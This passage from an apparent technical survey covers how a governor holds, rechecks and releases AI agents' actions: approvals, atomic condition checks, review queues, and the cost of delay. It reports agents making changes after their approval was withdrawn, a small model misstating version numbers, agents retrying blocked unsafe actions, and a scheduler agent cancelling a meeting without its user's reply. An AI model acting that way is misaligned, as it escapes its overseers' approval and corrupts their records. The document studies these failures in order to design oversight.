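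A governor can combine the two approaches by treating a new version number as a reason to recheck the held action. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATR that does this. In the paper's example, an £80 refund is awaiting approval under a £100 limit. If the limit falls to £90, ATR keeps the refund. If the customer's display name changes, ATR updates the name and continues. If someone corrects the record to show that the item wasn't defective, the agent has to plan again. ATR blocks the refund if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid it. ATR can also replan or block when an input changes and no precise condition covers it. This would catch the recall notice if the developer had linked that field to the order.

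In 210,000 runs, neither ATR nor a simpler system that replanned after every version change let an invalid action through. The simpler system replanned all 84,000 sound actions, while ATR replanned none of them. The runs repeat only 15 cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. The result therefore confirms that the method works when the conditions are complete, but it doesn't measure how often developers leave a condition out.

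Rechecking takes very little time. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds because it looked up only the conditions that a change could affect. Going through the whole record took 2,596 microseconds.

The governor can also look for changes during the wait. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes marking an action stale as soon as its evidence changes, though he hasn't tested the design. Early marking gives the agent time to prepare a new order before Wednesday. But a change notice can arrive late or get lost, so the governor still has to check the evidence at release, as ATR does.

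### The commit-guard experiments

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these checks on a real PostgreSQL database, using 16 infrastructure operations such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. One operation promotes a data snapshot that has passed validation. The promotion becomes unsafe if a later validation fails, but an update to an audit counter does not affect its safety. Both changes raise the snapshot's version number.

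In the first experiment, a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment for each check. For a check that runs separately from the write, that moment is between the check and the write. The experiment tested each method on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials without a change.

| Check before writing | Unsafe writes after harmful changes | Needless blocks after harmless changes | Median time |
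|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Any change anywhere | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Change in the record read | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition, in a separate step before the write | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Condition, in the same step as the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

Rechecking the condition in a separate step failed every time because the harmful change came after the check. The database has to test the condition and carry out the held action in one indivisible step.

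The second experiment is closer to normal use. One, four or sixteen programs, called writers, each made about 20 changes a second at random times. Four agents made 100 attempts each, with a gap of 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. These results are from the runs in which 10% of the writers' changes were harmless:

| Writers | Gap | Unsafe writes with no check | Needless blocks, any-change check | Unsafe writes, condition rechecked in the write |
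|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.2% | 92.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 s | 5.0% | 93.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.05 s | 3.0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 25.8% | 73.2% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.05 s | 9.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.3 s | 66.0% | 33.8% | 0% |

With one writer, unsafe writes rose from 5 to 20 in 400 attempts (1.2% to 5.0%). These counts are small, but the same increase appears with more writers. The results show that the risk grows with both the length of the wait and the amount of other activity. The rates don't predict what happens to a refund held for three days, because the gaps were fractions of a second and the changes were deliberately frequent.

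The rates of needless blocks above 90% are partly due to the test program, whose own setup work kept changing the database and triggering the any-change check. In the one-writer run with the shorter gap, a writer changed the agent's record in only 0.2% of the attempts that used this check. But a company's database also changes constantly, so the check would rarely be practical there. With sixteen writers, the rate fell to 33.8% because more of the changes were harmful and more of the blocks were therefore correct, not because the check worked better.

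The check on the record read did much better when there was only one writer, with needless block rates of 0% and 0.5%. The rate reached 45.5% with sixteen writers, the longer gap and mostly harmless changes. This check is good enough for records that rarely change during a hold. A record that many people edit will probably change during a hold of several days, so actions that depend on it need their conditions rechecked.

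Rechecking in a separate step failed completely in the first experiment but allowed at most 0.2% unsafe writes in this one, because the recheck came just before the write and changes rarely occurred in between. For a governor that releases an action after days, even an imperfect recheck at the last moment removes most of the risk.

Rechecking can't correct an action that has become wrong. With sixteen writers and the longer gap, only 38.8% of attempts ended safely with the recheck, compared with 34.0% without any check. The recheck mainly blocked harmful writes, leaving those actions undone.

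Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an approval expiring after the agent had read it. Rechecking the conditions missed all five, but checking whether the record the agent had read had since changed stopped the three that altered it. A developer who doubts that the conditions are complete could hold an irreversible action whenever the record changes without explanation.

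The governor should record version numbers itself. When the check relied on the number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the number it gave matched the version after the harmful change. When the software recorded the numbers, no unsafe writes got through.

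Clearly explaining why an action was blocked also reduces repeated attempts. When agents learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, they tried the same unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks. Naming the failed condition and giving its current value cut this rate to 1.6%. All four models in this test were small, so larger ones may need less explanation.

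### Data, evidence, policy and authority at one moment

Two held actions can each pass a recheck and still be invalid together, like the purchases by two agents that shared a $100,000 budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested 256 operations that drew on one budget with room for 50 transfers. Two systems that checked transfers without coordinating them let about 80 through. MasuGate, which handles actions that use the same budget one at a time, let through exactly 50.

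A governor can also wrongly release a single action because it checks the conditions at different times. Suppose the stock order requires a valid safety certificate from the supplier and the manager's approval. The governor confirms the certificate at 10:00, the certifier suspends it at 10:01, and the manager approves the order at 10:02. Both checks passed, but the order never had a valid certificate and the manager's approval at the same time.

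He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, call their remedy cognitive serializability. It covers four kinds of input: data such as the stock count, evidence such as the certificate, policy such as the spending limit, and authority such as the manager's approval. Write *J* for everything the agent saw. There must be a single moment *s* at which

value(*x*, *s*) = the value that the agent saw, for every *x* in *J*,

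and these values must stay protected until *d*, when the database has safely stored the result. Committed actions must also have the same effect on the database as if they had run one at a time. For data in the shop's own database, locks provide the protection. An outside certifier has to promise not to change its answer before *d*, or take part in the commit itself.

This strict version would stop the stock order if the price rose to $95. A weaker version, also defined by He and Yu, allows inputs to change as long as the order meets the current conditions and all the current values are protected at the same time. When 20% of transactions had changed inputs, the strict version committed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker one committed 92.8%.

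The checks added 3.22 milliseconds to a commit on average, and 8.41 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. With 32 simulated agents working at once, the weaker version reached 1,842 transactions a second and the strict one 1,418. These rates can't include the agents' thinking time, which averaged 1.4 seconds, because 32 agents working on one transaction each would then finish only about 23 a second. The rates are better read as the capacity of the checking system, which would rarely be the bottleneck.

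He and Yu report that their prototype handled all 28 of its test scenarios correctly, but one of the explanations is wrong. The weaker version released an order for 60 items on top of an existing 45, for a total of 105, although the cap was 80. Either the paper misstates the numbers or the system let an order exceed its cap, so the safety result needs an independent check.

Locks also delay other work. The prototype keeps its database locks while it waits for outside checks. If an order locks the jacket's stock record for 3 milliseconds, the shop can process about 300 changes to that record each second. If the certifier takes two seconds to answer, that drops to one change every two seconds, and a customer buying a jacket has to wait too. He and Yu ran the outside services on machines connected by a fast local network, and they don't report results for slow services.

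A lock held through the two-day wait would stop the shop from selling that jacket, so a governor should gather slow evidence without locks and take them only briefly, at release, for the final check. After a crash, the governor may also be unable to tell whether the order went through. The outside certifier must then keep its promise until somebody finds out, and there is no limit on how long that could take.

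### Binding an approval to what the person saw

A manager's approval can become stale like any other evidence. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that the user had approved even if the script's contents had changed since the approval. In the other twelve, the product ran something that the approval had never covered, such as a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't shown.

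To prevent both problems, the governor should store the exact action with the approval. For the stock order, that means the supplier, the item, the quantity, the maximum total and the delivery address. Before sending the order, the governor checks that it matches these details, that the manager hasn't withdrawn her approval, and that the facts her approval was based on are still true.

All of these facts must belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the order under Monday's price list, approves it again under Tuesday's, then withdraws the second approval. A governor that checks the facts separately might find that the first approval is still live and the second matches the current prices. It would then release the order, although no live approval covers those prices.

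An approval also needs an expiry time. Tsipursky's opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* suggests allowing a narrowly defined action for five minutes, so that permission for one payment can't authorise a later one. Santos-Grueiro's system can issue a single-use pass for one exact action, and admitting an action through the system took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than authorising it directly. A pass stays valid until it expires even if the manager changes her mind, so a shorter expiry leaves less time for an unwanted action to go through.

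An approval valid for five minutes would expire long before a three-day wait ended, so the governor should ask the manager for approval last, once the slower evidence has arrived. The limit on how long the order itself may wait is calculated separately.

The governor can't rely on the agent to notice a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition during the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, though in many of these runs the agent had no way to learn of the alteration. With a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0, but two smaller models still made 15 and 10 unauthorised changes. In 12 of the 15, the model had sent the change before a notice could arrive. Because a notice can arrive too late or be ignored,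 the service that carries out the action needs its own check.

When a material detail changes, the governor should cancel the approval and ask again. Tsipursky describes a purchase whose quantity and shipping address change two minutes after an employee approves it. But asking again after every small change would add to the prompts that people already approve out of habit. The manager can avoid some of this by approving a range. Since she approved a total of at most $10,000, a price of $95 needs no new decision. At $105, the governor would show her the new total of $10,500 beside her limit.

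## Calculating how long an action should wait

A governor should hold an action only while the expected benefit of more evidence outweighs the harm of further delay. To apply this rule, a developer has to estimate how often the agent is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do, how many of them a check would catch, and how much harm the delay does.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a governor can release an action now or hold it for another *d* minutes while a check runs. Write ℓ for the expected loss from releasing it now, which is the chance that the action is wrong multiplied by the cost of the mistake. The check removes an amount *B* of that loss. Waiting adds *D* for the delay, *K* for the check, and *F* for the sound actions that the check wrongly rejects. The expected cost of waiting is therefore ℓ − *B* + *D* + *K* + *F*, which is lower than ℓ when

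*B* > *D* + *K* + *F*.

If evidence arrives steadily, the governor can apply this test minute by minute and stop waiting when another minute would do more harm than good. This method fails when the evidence arrives all at once. For the torn jacket, no evidence arrives on Tuesday or Wednesday, so a governor that looked only one day ahead would stop waiting on Monday, even if Thursday's scan justified waiting all three days. The governor has to compare the total benefit and total harm of each possible wait.

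### An invented example: 1,000 refunds a day

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, of which 2% are wrong, and each wrong one costs the shop $200. A check catches 80% of the wrong refunds. It also rejects 3% of the correct ones, and each of those rejections costs $10 in complaints and rework. Each check costs $0.50, and each minute of delay costs $0.10 per refund. The shop can hold every refund for five minutes, or only the riskiest 10%, which contain 70% of the wrong refunds.

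| Per day | Hold every refund | Hold the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds held | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds among them | 20 | 14 |
| Loss averted | $3,200 | $2,240 |
| Cost of rejecting sound refunds | $294 | $26 |
| Cost of checks | $500 | $50 |
| Cost of delay | $500 | $50 |
| Net gain over releasing everything | $1,906 | $2,114 |

Holding everything earns $2,406 before delay and loses $100 for each minute, so it breaks even at about 24 minutes.

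The selective policy wins because the other 900 refunds contain only six errors. Checking those 900 would earn $242 a day before delay, and each minute of delay would cost $90. Holding everything is therefore better only if the delay is under about 2.7 minutes. For a single refund with probability *p* of being wrong, a five-minute hold pays when

*p* × 0.80 × $200 > (1 − *p*) × 0.03 × $10 + $0.50 + $0.50,

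or when *p* is above roughly 0.8%. The error rate is 14% among the riskiest refunds and 0.67% among the rest.

All this assumes that the shop can rank refunds by risk instantly and at no cost. If the 10% ranked riskiest contained less than about 64% of the errors, holding every refund for five minutes would be better.

### The value of information

Decision theory has a general name for the benefit of a check. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after seeing the answer, minus the expected result of deciding now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. Write *b* for the agent's current beliefs, *b*<sub>y</sub> for its beliefs after the answer *y*, and *U*(θ, *a*) for the value of action *a* when the truth is θ. Then

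*V*(*b*) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*),

VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*<sub>y</sub>) − *V*(*b*).

The agent subtracts the cost of each possible question from its value and asks the one with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the agent acts.

For an average refund in the example, the expected loss is $4.00 if it is released now and $9.80 if it is refused now, so release is the best immediate choice. Deciding after the check lowers the expected loss to $1.09, so the information is worth $2.91. Subtracting the costs of the check and the delay leaves $1.91 per refund, which gives the table's $1,906 for 1,000 refunds.

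The table's other column covers the riskiest 100 refunds each day. Releasing them all would lose $2,800, while refusing them all would cost $860. Checking them brings the total cost to $686, which is only $174 less than refusing them all. If the delay exceeded 22 minutes, refusing them all would be cheaper. But before adopting that policy, the shop should question its $10 estimate for the cost of refusing an honest customer, because refusing 86 of them a day would probably cost far more in lost business.

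An answer has value only if it could change what happens next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that information has no positive value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorisation, nor the value of its later actions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to grade agents. Its benchmark turns each task into an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan might be if a fact stayed unknown, and no human has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

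Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule that asked questions until the model's confidence reached a fixed threshold. Such a rule uses the same threshold for both tasks, although a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

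In this method, the language model estimates the probabilities itself, though a governor could instead take them from records of past refunds. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop when the next question would be useful only if followed by a second.

### Wald's sequential test

Sometimes evidence arrives in pieces, and the governor has to judge after each piece whether it has enough. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how a method for this came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. The US Navy normally compared two projectiles by firing a fixed number of pairs, such as 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, who developed the sequential probability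 ratio test.

For a refund, the test compares two hypotheses: the refund is sound, or it is wrong. Each piece of evidence *z* has a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing *z* if the refund is wrong divided by the probability of seeing it if the refund is sound. The governor multiplies these ratios together to get *L* and compares the result with two thresholds:

- If *L* ≥ *A*, reject the refund.
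- If *L* ≤ *B*, release it.
- Otherwise, hold it and get the next piece of evidence.

The thresholds depend on two error rates. Write α for the chance of rejecting a sound refund and β for the chance of releasing a wrong one. Wald recommended

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

The error rates from the refund example, α = 3% and β = 20%, give thresholds of 26.7 and 0.21. The ratios below are invented too.

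| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | *L* so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier doesn't recognise the tracking number | 4 | 4 | Hold |
| A photo shows a tear in the right jacket | 0.5 | 2 | Hold |
| The customer has made ten purchases and no returns | 0.5 | 1 | Hold |
| The warehouse scans the parcel | 0.1 | 0.1 | Release |

If the second and third pieces of evidence had been as suspicious as the first, *L* would have reached 64 and the governor would have rejected the refund after three pieces. The test ends sooner in clear cases than in doubtful ones. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

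The formulas don't include costs, so the developer has to consider them when choosing α and β, along with how often each case occurs. In the refund example, a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a false rejection, but sound refunds are 49 times as common as unsound ones. Raising the false rejection rate by one percentage point therefore costs $98 a day, while raising the wrong release rate by one point costs $40.

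QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with target error rates of 5% and 10%. The actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, and the tests stopped after 1.59 observations on average. For a governor, error rates below the target mean that some holds lasted longer than the target required. Tests also took longer when the two hypotheses predicted similar evidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. If a photo and a written complaint both come from the same dishonest customer, counting them separately overstates the case for release. The same problem can arise when a governor queries several model reviewers, because two models with similar training may make the same mistake, and the second opinion then adds little. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) studies a procedure that queries language models one at a time, choosing which to query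 next, until one answer is probable enough.

The test also doesn't set a deadline. A governor that relies on it alone can keep waiting for evidence after the delay has done more harm than the mistake would have, so it still needs to compare the two harms.

### Waiting in a reviewer's queue

The refund example treats a five-minute delay as given. When a person does the check, the delay depends on how many actions the governor sends her. Suppose a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour. The simplest queueing model gives the mean time from arrival to decision, including the review, as

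*W* = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests she can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time she is busy | Mean wait plus review | Total delay added by one more request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 30 hours |

In this model, one reviewer takes requests in order, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and review times vary randomly with an average of two minutes (an exponential distribution). Nobody withdraws a request, the buffer never fills, and the queue has run long enough to reach a steady state. Real requests often arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer. At 30 or more arrivals an hour, the average wait grows without limit.

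The last column counts the extra delay to every request in the queue, which changes the refund calculation. If the reviewer's check has the same cost and accuracy as in the example, checking an average refund is worth $2.41 before delay. At 20 arrivals an hour, one more refund adds a total of $1.80 in delay costs, so it is worth sending. At 27 an hour, it adds $20. The best rate is about 21 an hour, which gives a mean time of seven minutes. If the shop kept adding refunds until the mean reached 24 minutes, the earlier break-even point, the delays would cancel the entire benefit of the checks. Sending only the riskiest 10% over an eight-hour day would mean 12 or 13 an hour and a mean time of 3.4 minutes.

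*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) criticises methods that assign a fixed penalty to asking an expert, because the main drawback is often the delay to everyone behind the new request. In its mathematical model, the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more when the automated system becomes less reliable. These two responses conflict if the system deteriorates while the queue is long. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can keep mistakes within the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly.

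Longer reviews have a similar effect. If our reviewer took 2.2 minutes per request instead of 2, the mean time at 27 arrivals an hour would rise from 20 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the waiting time that each review imposes on other tasks against that review, so a review is worthwhile only when the risk is high enough. The extra 12 seconds might still be worthwhile, but the shop would have to send her fewer requests or hire a colleague. If two reviewers each took 2 minutes per request and shared one queue of 54 requests an hour, the mean time would be 10.5 minutes, compared with 20 if each had a separate queue of 27.

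*SARC* (2026) concludes that developers must decide how many reviewers to employ when they choose which actions need approval. The paper also requires the system to deny an action by default if no reviewer can reach it in time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead caps total review time per period, such as 100 hours a week, so reviewers don't have to rush, but actions that don't fit under the cap stay in the backlog.

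### Dependent and independent steps

Several holds in one task may add up or overlap. If step 2 needs the result of step 1, its hold can't begin until the first has ended, so three dependent steps with five-minute holds take 15 minutes longer. If the steps are independent and the agent proposes them together, all three holds can run at the same time and add only five minutes. If a task has both dependent and independent steps, the added time is the largest total hold time along any chain of dependent steps.

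Overlapping holds save less time when the waits vary, because the task has to wait for the slowest. If each of three waits is exponential, as before, with a mean of five minutes, the slowest takes 9.2 minutes on average, still much less than the 15 minutes they would take in sequence. The saving shrinks further if all three requests go to the same reviewer, who can read only one at a time.

The same arithmetic applies when one action needs several pieces of evidence. The waits for a supplier's certificate and a stock count can overlap. An approval that expires soon after it is given still has to come last, so its wait is added to the longer of those two waits.

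### Ask, buy time or act

A person may take an unpredictable time to reply, or never reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, treat this as a problem of planning several moves ahead. An agent can ask a person to decide, act on its own judgement, or gain time by changing the arrangements around the decision, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of these moves. For example, *e*(5)*A* means "ask the person, wait up to five minutes, then act", and *eDA* means "ask, gain time, then act".

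The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. For *eA*, in which the agent takes the decision back at time *T*, this is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> *P*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>e</sub> − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W*(*T*)] ∫<sub>T</sub><sup>∞</sup> *P*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *P*(*t*) describes when the person is likely to reply, *Q*<sub>e</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the expected quality of the person's decision and the agent's, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of waiting until *t*. The first part applies when the person replies in time, and the second applies when the agent acts without a reply.

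The agent should therefore take the decision back if the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement. But if the cost of waiting rises at a constant rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, the expected cost and benefit of further waiting never change, so the agent should keep waiting if it was right to ask in the first place. A time limit makes sense when the cost of waiting accelerates, for example as more people gather in a meeting room.

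Scerri and colleagues also found that arranging extra time is worthwhile only when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If the person is unlikely to answer, the agent accepts the drawbacks of extra time and probably still gets no answer. If she is likely to answer soon, the wait will probably be short, so extra time does little to reduce the harm of waiting. A simplified, invented example shows a similar pattern. A shop must promise a customer an answer in one hour or two, and a manager replies in any given hour with probability *q*. The second hour helps only if she misses the first and replies in the second, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). Suppose her judgement is worth $20 and the longer promise costs $3. The second hour is then worth promising only if *q* is between about 18% and 82%.

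Scerri and colleagues showed that any number of delays can be optimal, depending on the harm from waiting, the chance of a reply and the quality of the decisions, so no fixed number is best everywhere. A second delay may annoy people more than the first, and it may gain less because the first has already made the harm from waiting grow more slowly.

A research group at the University of Southern California learned about bad strategies from its own meeting scheduler, part of a system called Electric Elves. About ten members used it from June to December 2000, each with an agent that could postpone or cancel meetings for them. In the first version, the agent learned rules from its user's past choices. When a rule required it to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted alone. One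 agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The learned rule was working as intended, but it didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The replacement compared whole sequences of moves and their costs. It made a wrong cancellation very expensive, so the agent asked first, and it ruled out a fourth postponement. The model's estimates show why one strategy wouldn't do (higher is better):

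| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Users replied in about five minutes at their desks but took about an hour on a handheld device. When the user was away, extending the time for a reply therefore lost more than it gained. Asking the user and waiting indefinitely scored far below zero in every case, partly because the model used an exponentially growing penalty for waiting.

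The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and didn't repeat the serious mistakes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the researchers tested their own system on their own group and had no comparison group. The choice at the end is also harder for a governor that handles payments, because wrongly postponing a meeting does little harm, whereas a wrong payment may be unrecoverable. For payments, "act" may therefore have to mean refusing the payment.

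### Time taken from the next decision

The refund example puts a fixed price of $0.10 on each minute. If a hold stops the agent from working, the price also includes whatever the agent could have done in that minute. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, study this trade-off in simulated animals looking for food. Their reward-seeking forager maximises

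ρ = average reward / (average decision time + average interval between decisions).

At each step the forager either takes another observation or commits to a choice. Observing longer improves the current choice but leaves less time for later ones. The best rule comes from working backwards from the end of the forager's time budget and comparing the two options at each belief it might hold.

Suppose that handling a refund takes the agent a minute and is worth $6 to the shop before losses from mistakes. Without the check, the shop gains $6.00 − $4.00 = $2.00 per refund, or $2.00 a minute. With the check, it gains $3.91 per refund, but an agent that sits idle during the hold needs six minutes for each, so the shop gains only $0.65 a minute. If the agent instead puts the refund in a buffer and starts the next one, the shop gains $3.91 for each minute of the agent's work. So when more refunds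 are always waiting, the check is worthwhile with a buffer but not without one. Atomix's stress test showed a similar contrast, because agents under a single lock sat idle during one another's model calls.

Barendregt and colleagues also simulated a forager that tried to reduce its uncertainty instead of maximising reward. It collected slightly less reward on average, but its results varied less. A shop that could not survive a bad month might reasonably accept the same trade-off and check more than it would to minimise its average cost.

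### Inputs that are hard to estimate

The results of these calculations look more precise than they are, because the inputs are uncertain. If a shop audited 1,000 refunds and found 20 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. The gain from holding everything would then be between about $600 and $3,700 a day. The share of errors that human reviewers catch is just as uncertain, since the experiments found rates from 14% to 60%. The cost of delay may also rise unevenly. A customer may not notice a five-minute wait but might cancel her account after five days. Wang and Rachev add that error rates can drift, so an old audit may not reflect the current rate.

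The loss from rare severe errors is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose a few refunds expose the shop to an organised fraud costing $100,000, but the shop has seen no cases in 30 days at 1,000 refunds a day. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000 refunds (with 95% confidence). The expected daily loss from this fraud could therefore be anything from nothing to $10,000, while all the ordinary errors together cost $4,000.

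Such a loss could reverse the choice between the two policies. Holding the 900 less risky refunds for five minutes loses $208 a day on the ordinary figures. If the check catches 80% of frauds, holding them would break even with one $100,000 fraud among those refunds every 12 or 13 months. The shop would need years of records to estimate such a rate, and a risk score based on ordinary errors might rank the fraudulent refunds as safe. The shop can limit the possible loss without that estimate, for example by always holding refunds above a certain amount and capping the agent's total daily payouts.

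## Saving time by working ahead of the decision

A hold wastes less time if the agent can do useful work while it waits. An agent with a held refund can turn to another customer, or it can continue the same task in a provisional copy of its environment, assuming the governor will release the refund. If the governor releases it, the agent keeps the work. Otherwise the agent discards the copy, much as Atomix discards the buffered calls of an aborted transaction. This is called speculative execution, and processors have long used it to run instructions before establishing whether a program needs them.

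Suppose a coding agent asks permission to upgrade a library. During the review, it upgrades the library in a copy of the project, repairs the code that breaks and runs the tests. Write *w* for the length of the wait, *f* for the time that the follow-up work takes, and *p* for the chance of release. The expected saving is then

*p* × min(*w*, *f*).

If the review takes two minutes and the repairs take ten, the agent saves two minutes by working ahead whenever the reviewer approves. Codex's reviewer approved about 99% of requests, so work done before approval would rarely be wasted there. For the torn jacket, the wait is three days but the follow-up is one short email, so working ahead saves only the seconds needed to draft it.

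Researchers have mainly tested speculation as a way to shorten delays inside the agent's own loop, by guessing the model's next action or a tool's response. Their methods for keeping and discarding work also apply to guesses about a governor's decision, but their accuracy figures don't.

### One round of LEAP

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, a different team from ECLoop's, pair an agent's main model with a much smaller one that guesses what the main model will do. In the main tests, the two models had about 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The agent works in rounds:

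1. **Guess.** The small model writes up to *k* next actions, one after another. Each runs in a copy of the environment, so the next guess can use its result.
2. **Check.** The main model receives up to *k* + 1 contexts at once: the current one and the one that follows each guess. For each, it works out what it would do next.
3. **Commit.** LEAP accepts the guesses in order until one differs from the main model's choice, then adds the main model's own choice at that point. It adopts the copy in which the accepted guesses ran and cancels any checks it no longer needs.

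Suppose a customer-service agent runs with *k* = 3. The small model predicts that the agent will open order 4417, look up the return parcel and draft an apology. The main model chooses the same two lookups, but would then check for an earlier refund instead of apologising. LEAP keeps the two lookups and adds the refund check, so the agent advances three actions in roughly the time the main model needs for one. If the first prediction is wrong, the agent still advances one action, but the round takes a little longer than an ordinary step.

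### What a match guarantees

LEAP guarantees that each action it commits matches the main model's output in the same context, but it doesn't guarantee that a whole run will match. Serving software produces slightly different numerical results when it handles several requests together, and over a long chain of reasoning these differences can change a decision. On TaskBench, a set of planning tasks, 83% of runs with LEAP made the same decisions as the main model alone, compared with only 1.3% on τ²-bench, which uses telecom support tickets. Success rates barely changed, though. In 16 comparisons on tasks with real tool calls, LEAP never changed the number of successful tasks by more than three.

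A match also doesn't show that the action is right. One of the main models, Qwen3-32B, solved 22 of 40 τ²-bench tasks alone and 23 with LEAP, so many runs failed even though every action was the model's own. If the main model would pay the jacket refund on Monday and the small model guesses the same action, LEAP accepts the guess even if paying then is a mistake. "Commit" in LEAP therefore means only that the agent has chosen an action. If the action is irreversible, it must still go to the governor as a proposal.

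Other systems judge the outcome of provisional work instead of requiring a match. In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) let agents that search for stock-market signals skip several feedback cycles and keep the result only if it passes a series of quality checks. If it fails, the system returns to its exact earlier state. An accepted result may differ from what the slow process would have produced, so the design depends on the quality of its checks. A governor that let an agent keep provisional work because the tests passed would depend on those tests in the same way.

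### How many actions a round gains

Suppose the main model accepts each guess with probability *a*, independently of the others. The round uses the *j*-th guess only if the first *j* are all correct, which has probability *a*<sup>j</sup>. Adding the main model's own action gives the expected number of committed actions:

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*<sup>k</sup> = (1 − *a*<sup>k+1</sup>)/(1 − *a*).

For *a* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, this is about 2.2. Guessing further ahead adds little, because the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. With *k* = 10, the main model would run up to 11 checks per round to gain about 2.5 actions.

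In practice, rounds produce fewer actions than the formula predicts. On OpenAGI, another set of planning tasks, the main model accepted 75% of guesses. At that rate, the formula predicts 2.7 actions per round, but LEAP averaged 2.05, mainly because the tasks have only about four steps and often end in the middle of a round.

Time saved also depends on what the round costs. Write *c* for the committed actions per round, β for the wait for the slowest check that the round needs, and *D* for the time spent guessing, both measured in ordinary steps of the main model. If tools respond quickly, the speed-up is about

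*c* / (β + *D*).

On OpenAGI this gives 2.05 / (1.19 + 0.18) = 1.50, which matches the measured result.

| Benchmark | *k* | Guesses accepted (Qwen3) | Actions per round (Qwen3) | Speed-up, Qwen3-32B | Speed-up, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 3 | 75% | 2.05 | 1.50× | 1.55× |
| TaskBench | 3 | 70% | 1.94 | 1.38× | 1.60× |
| τ²-bench | 2 | 65% | 1.92 | 1.61× | 1.63× |
| BFCL | 2 | 53% | 1.44 | 1.18× | 1.10× |

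A speed-up of 1.61 means tasks took 38% less time. BFCL, a function-calling test, gained least because its tasks are conversations. A round can't run past the user's next message, and the agent takes only 2.6 steps on average between messages.

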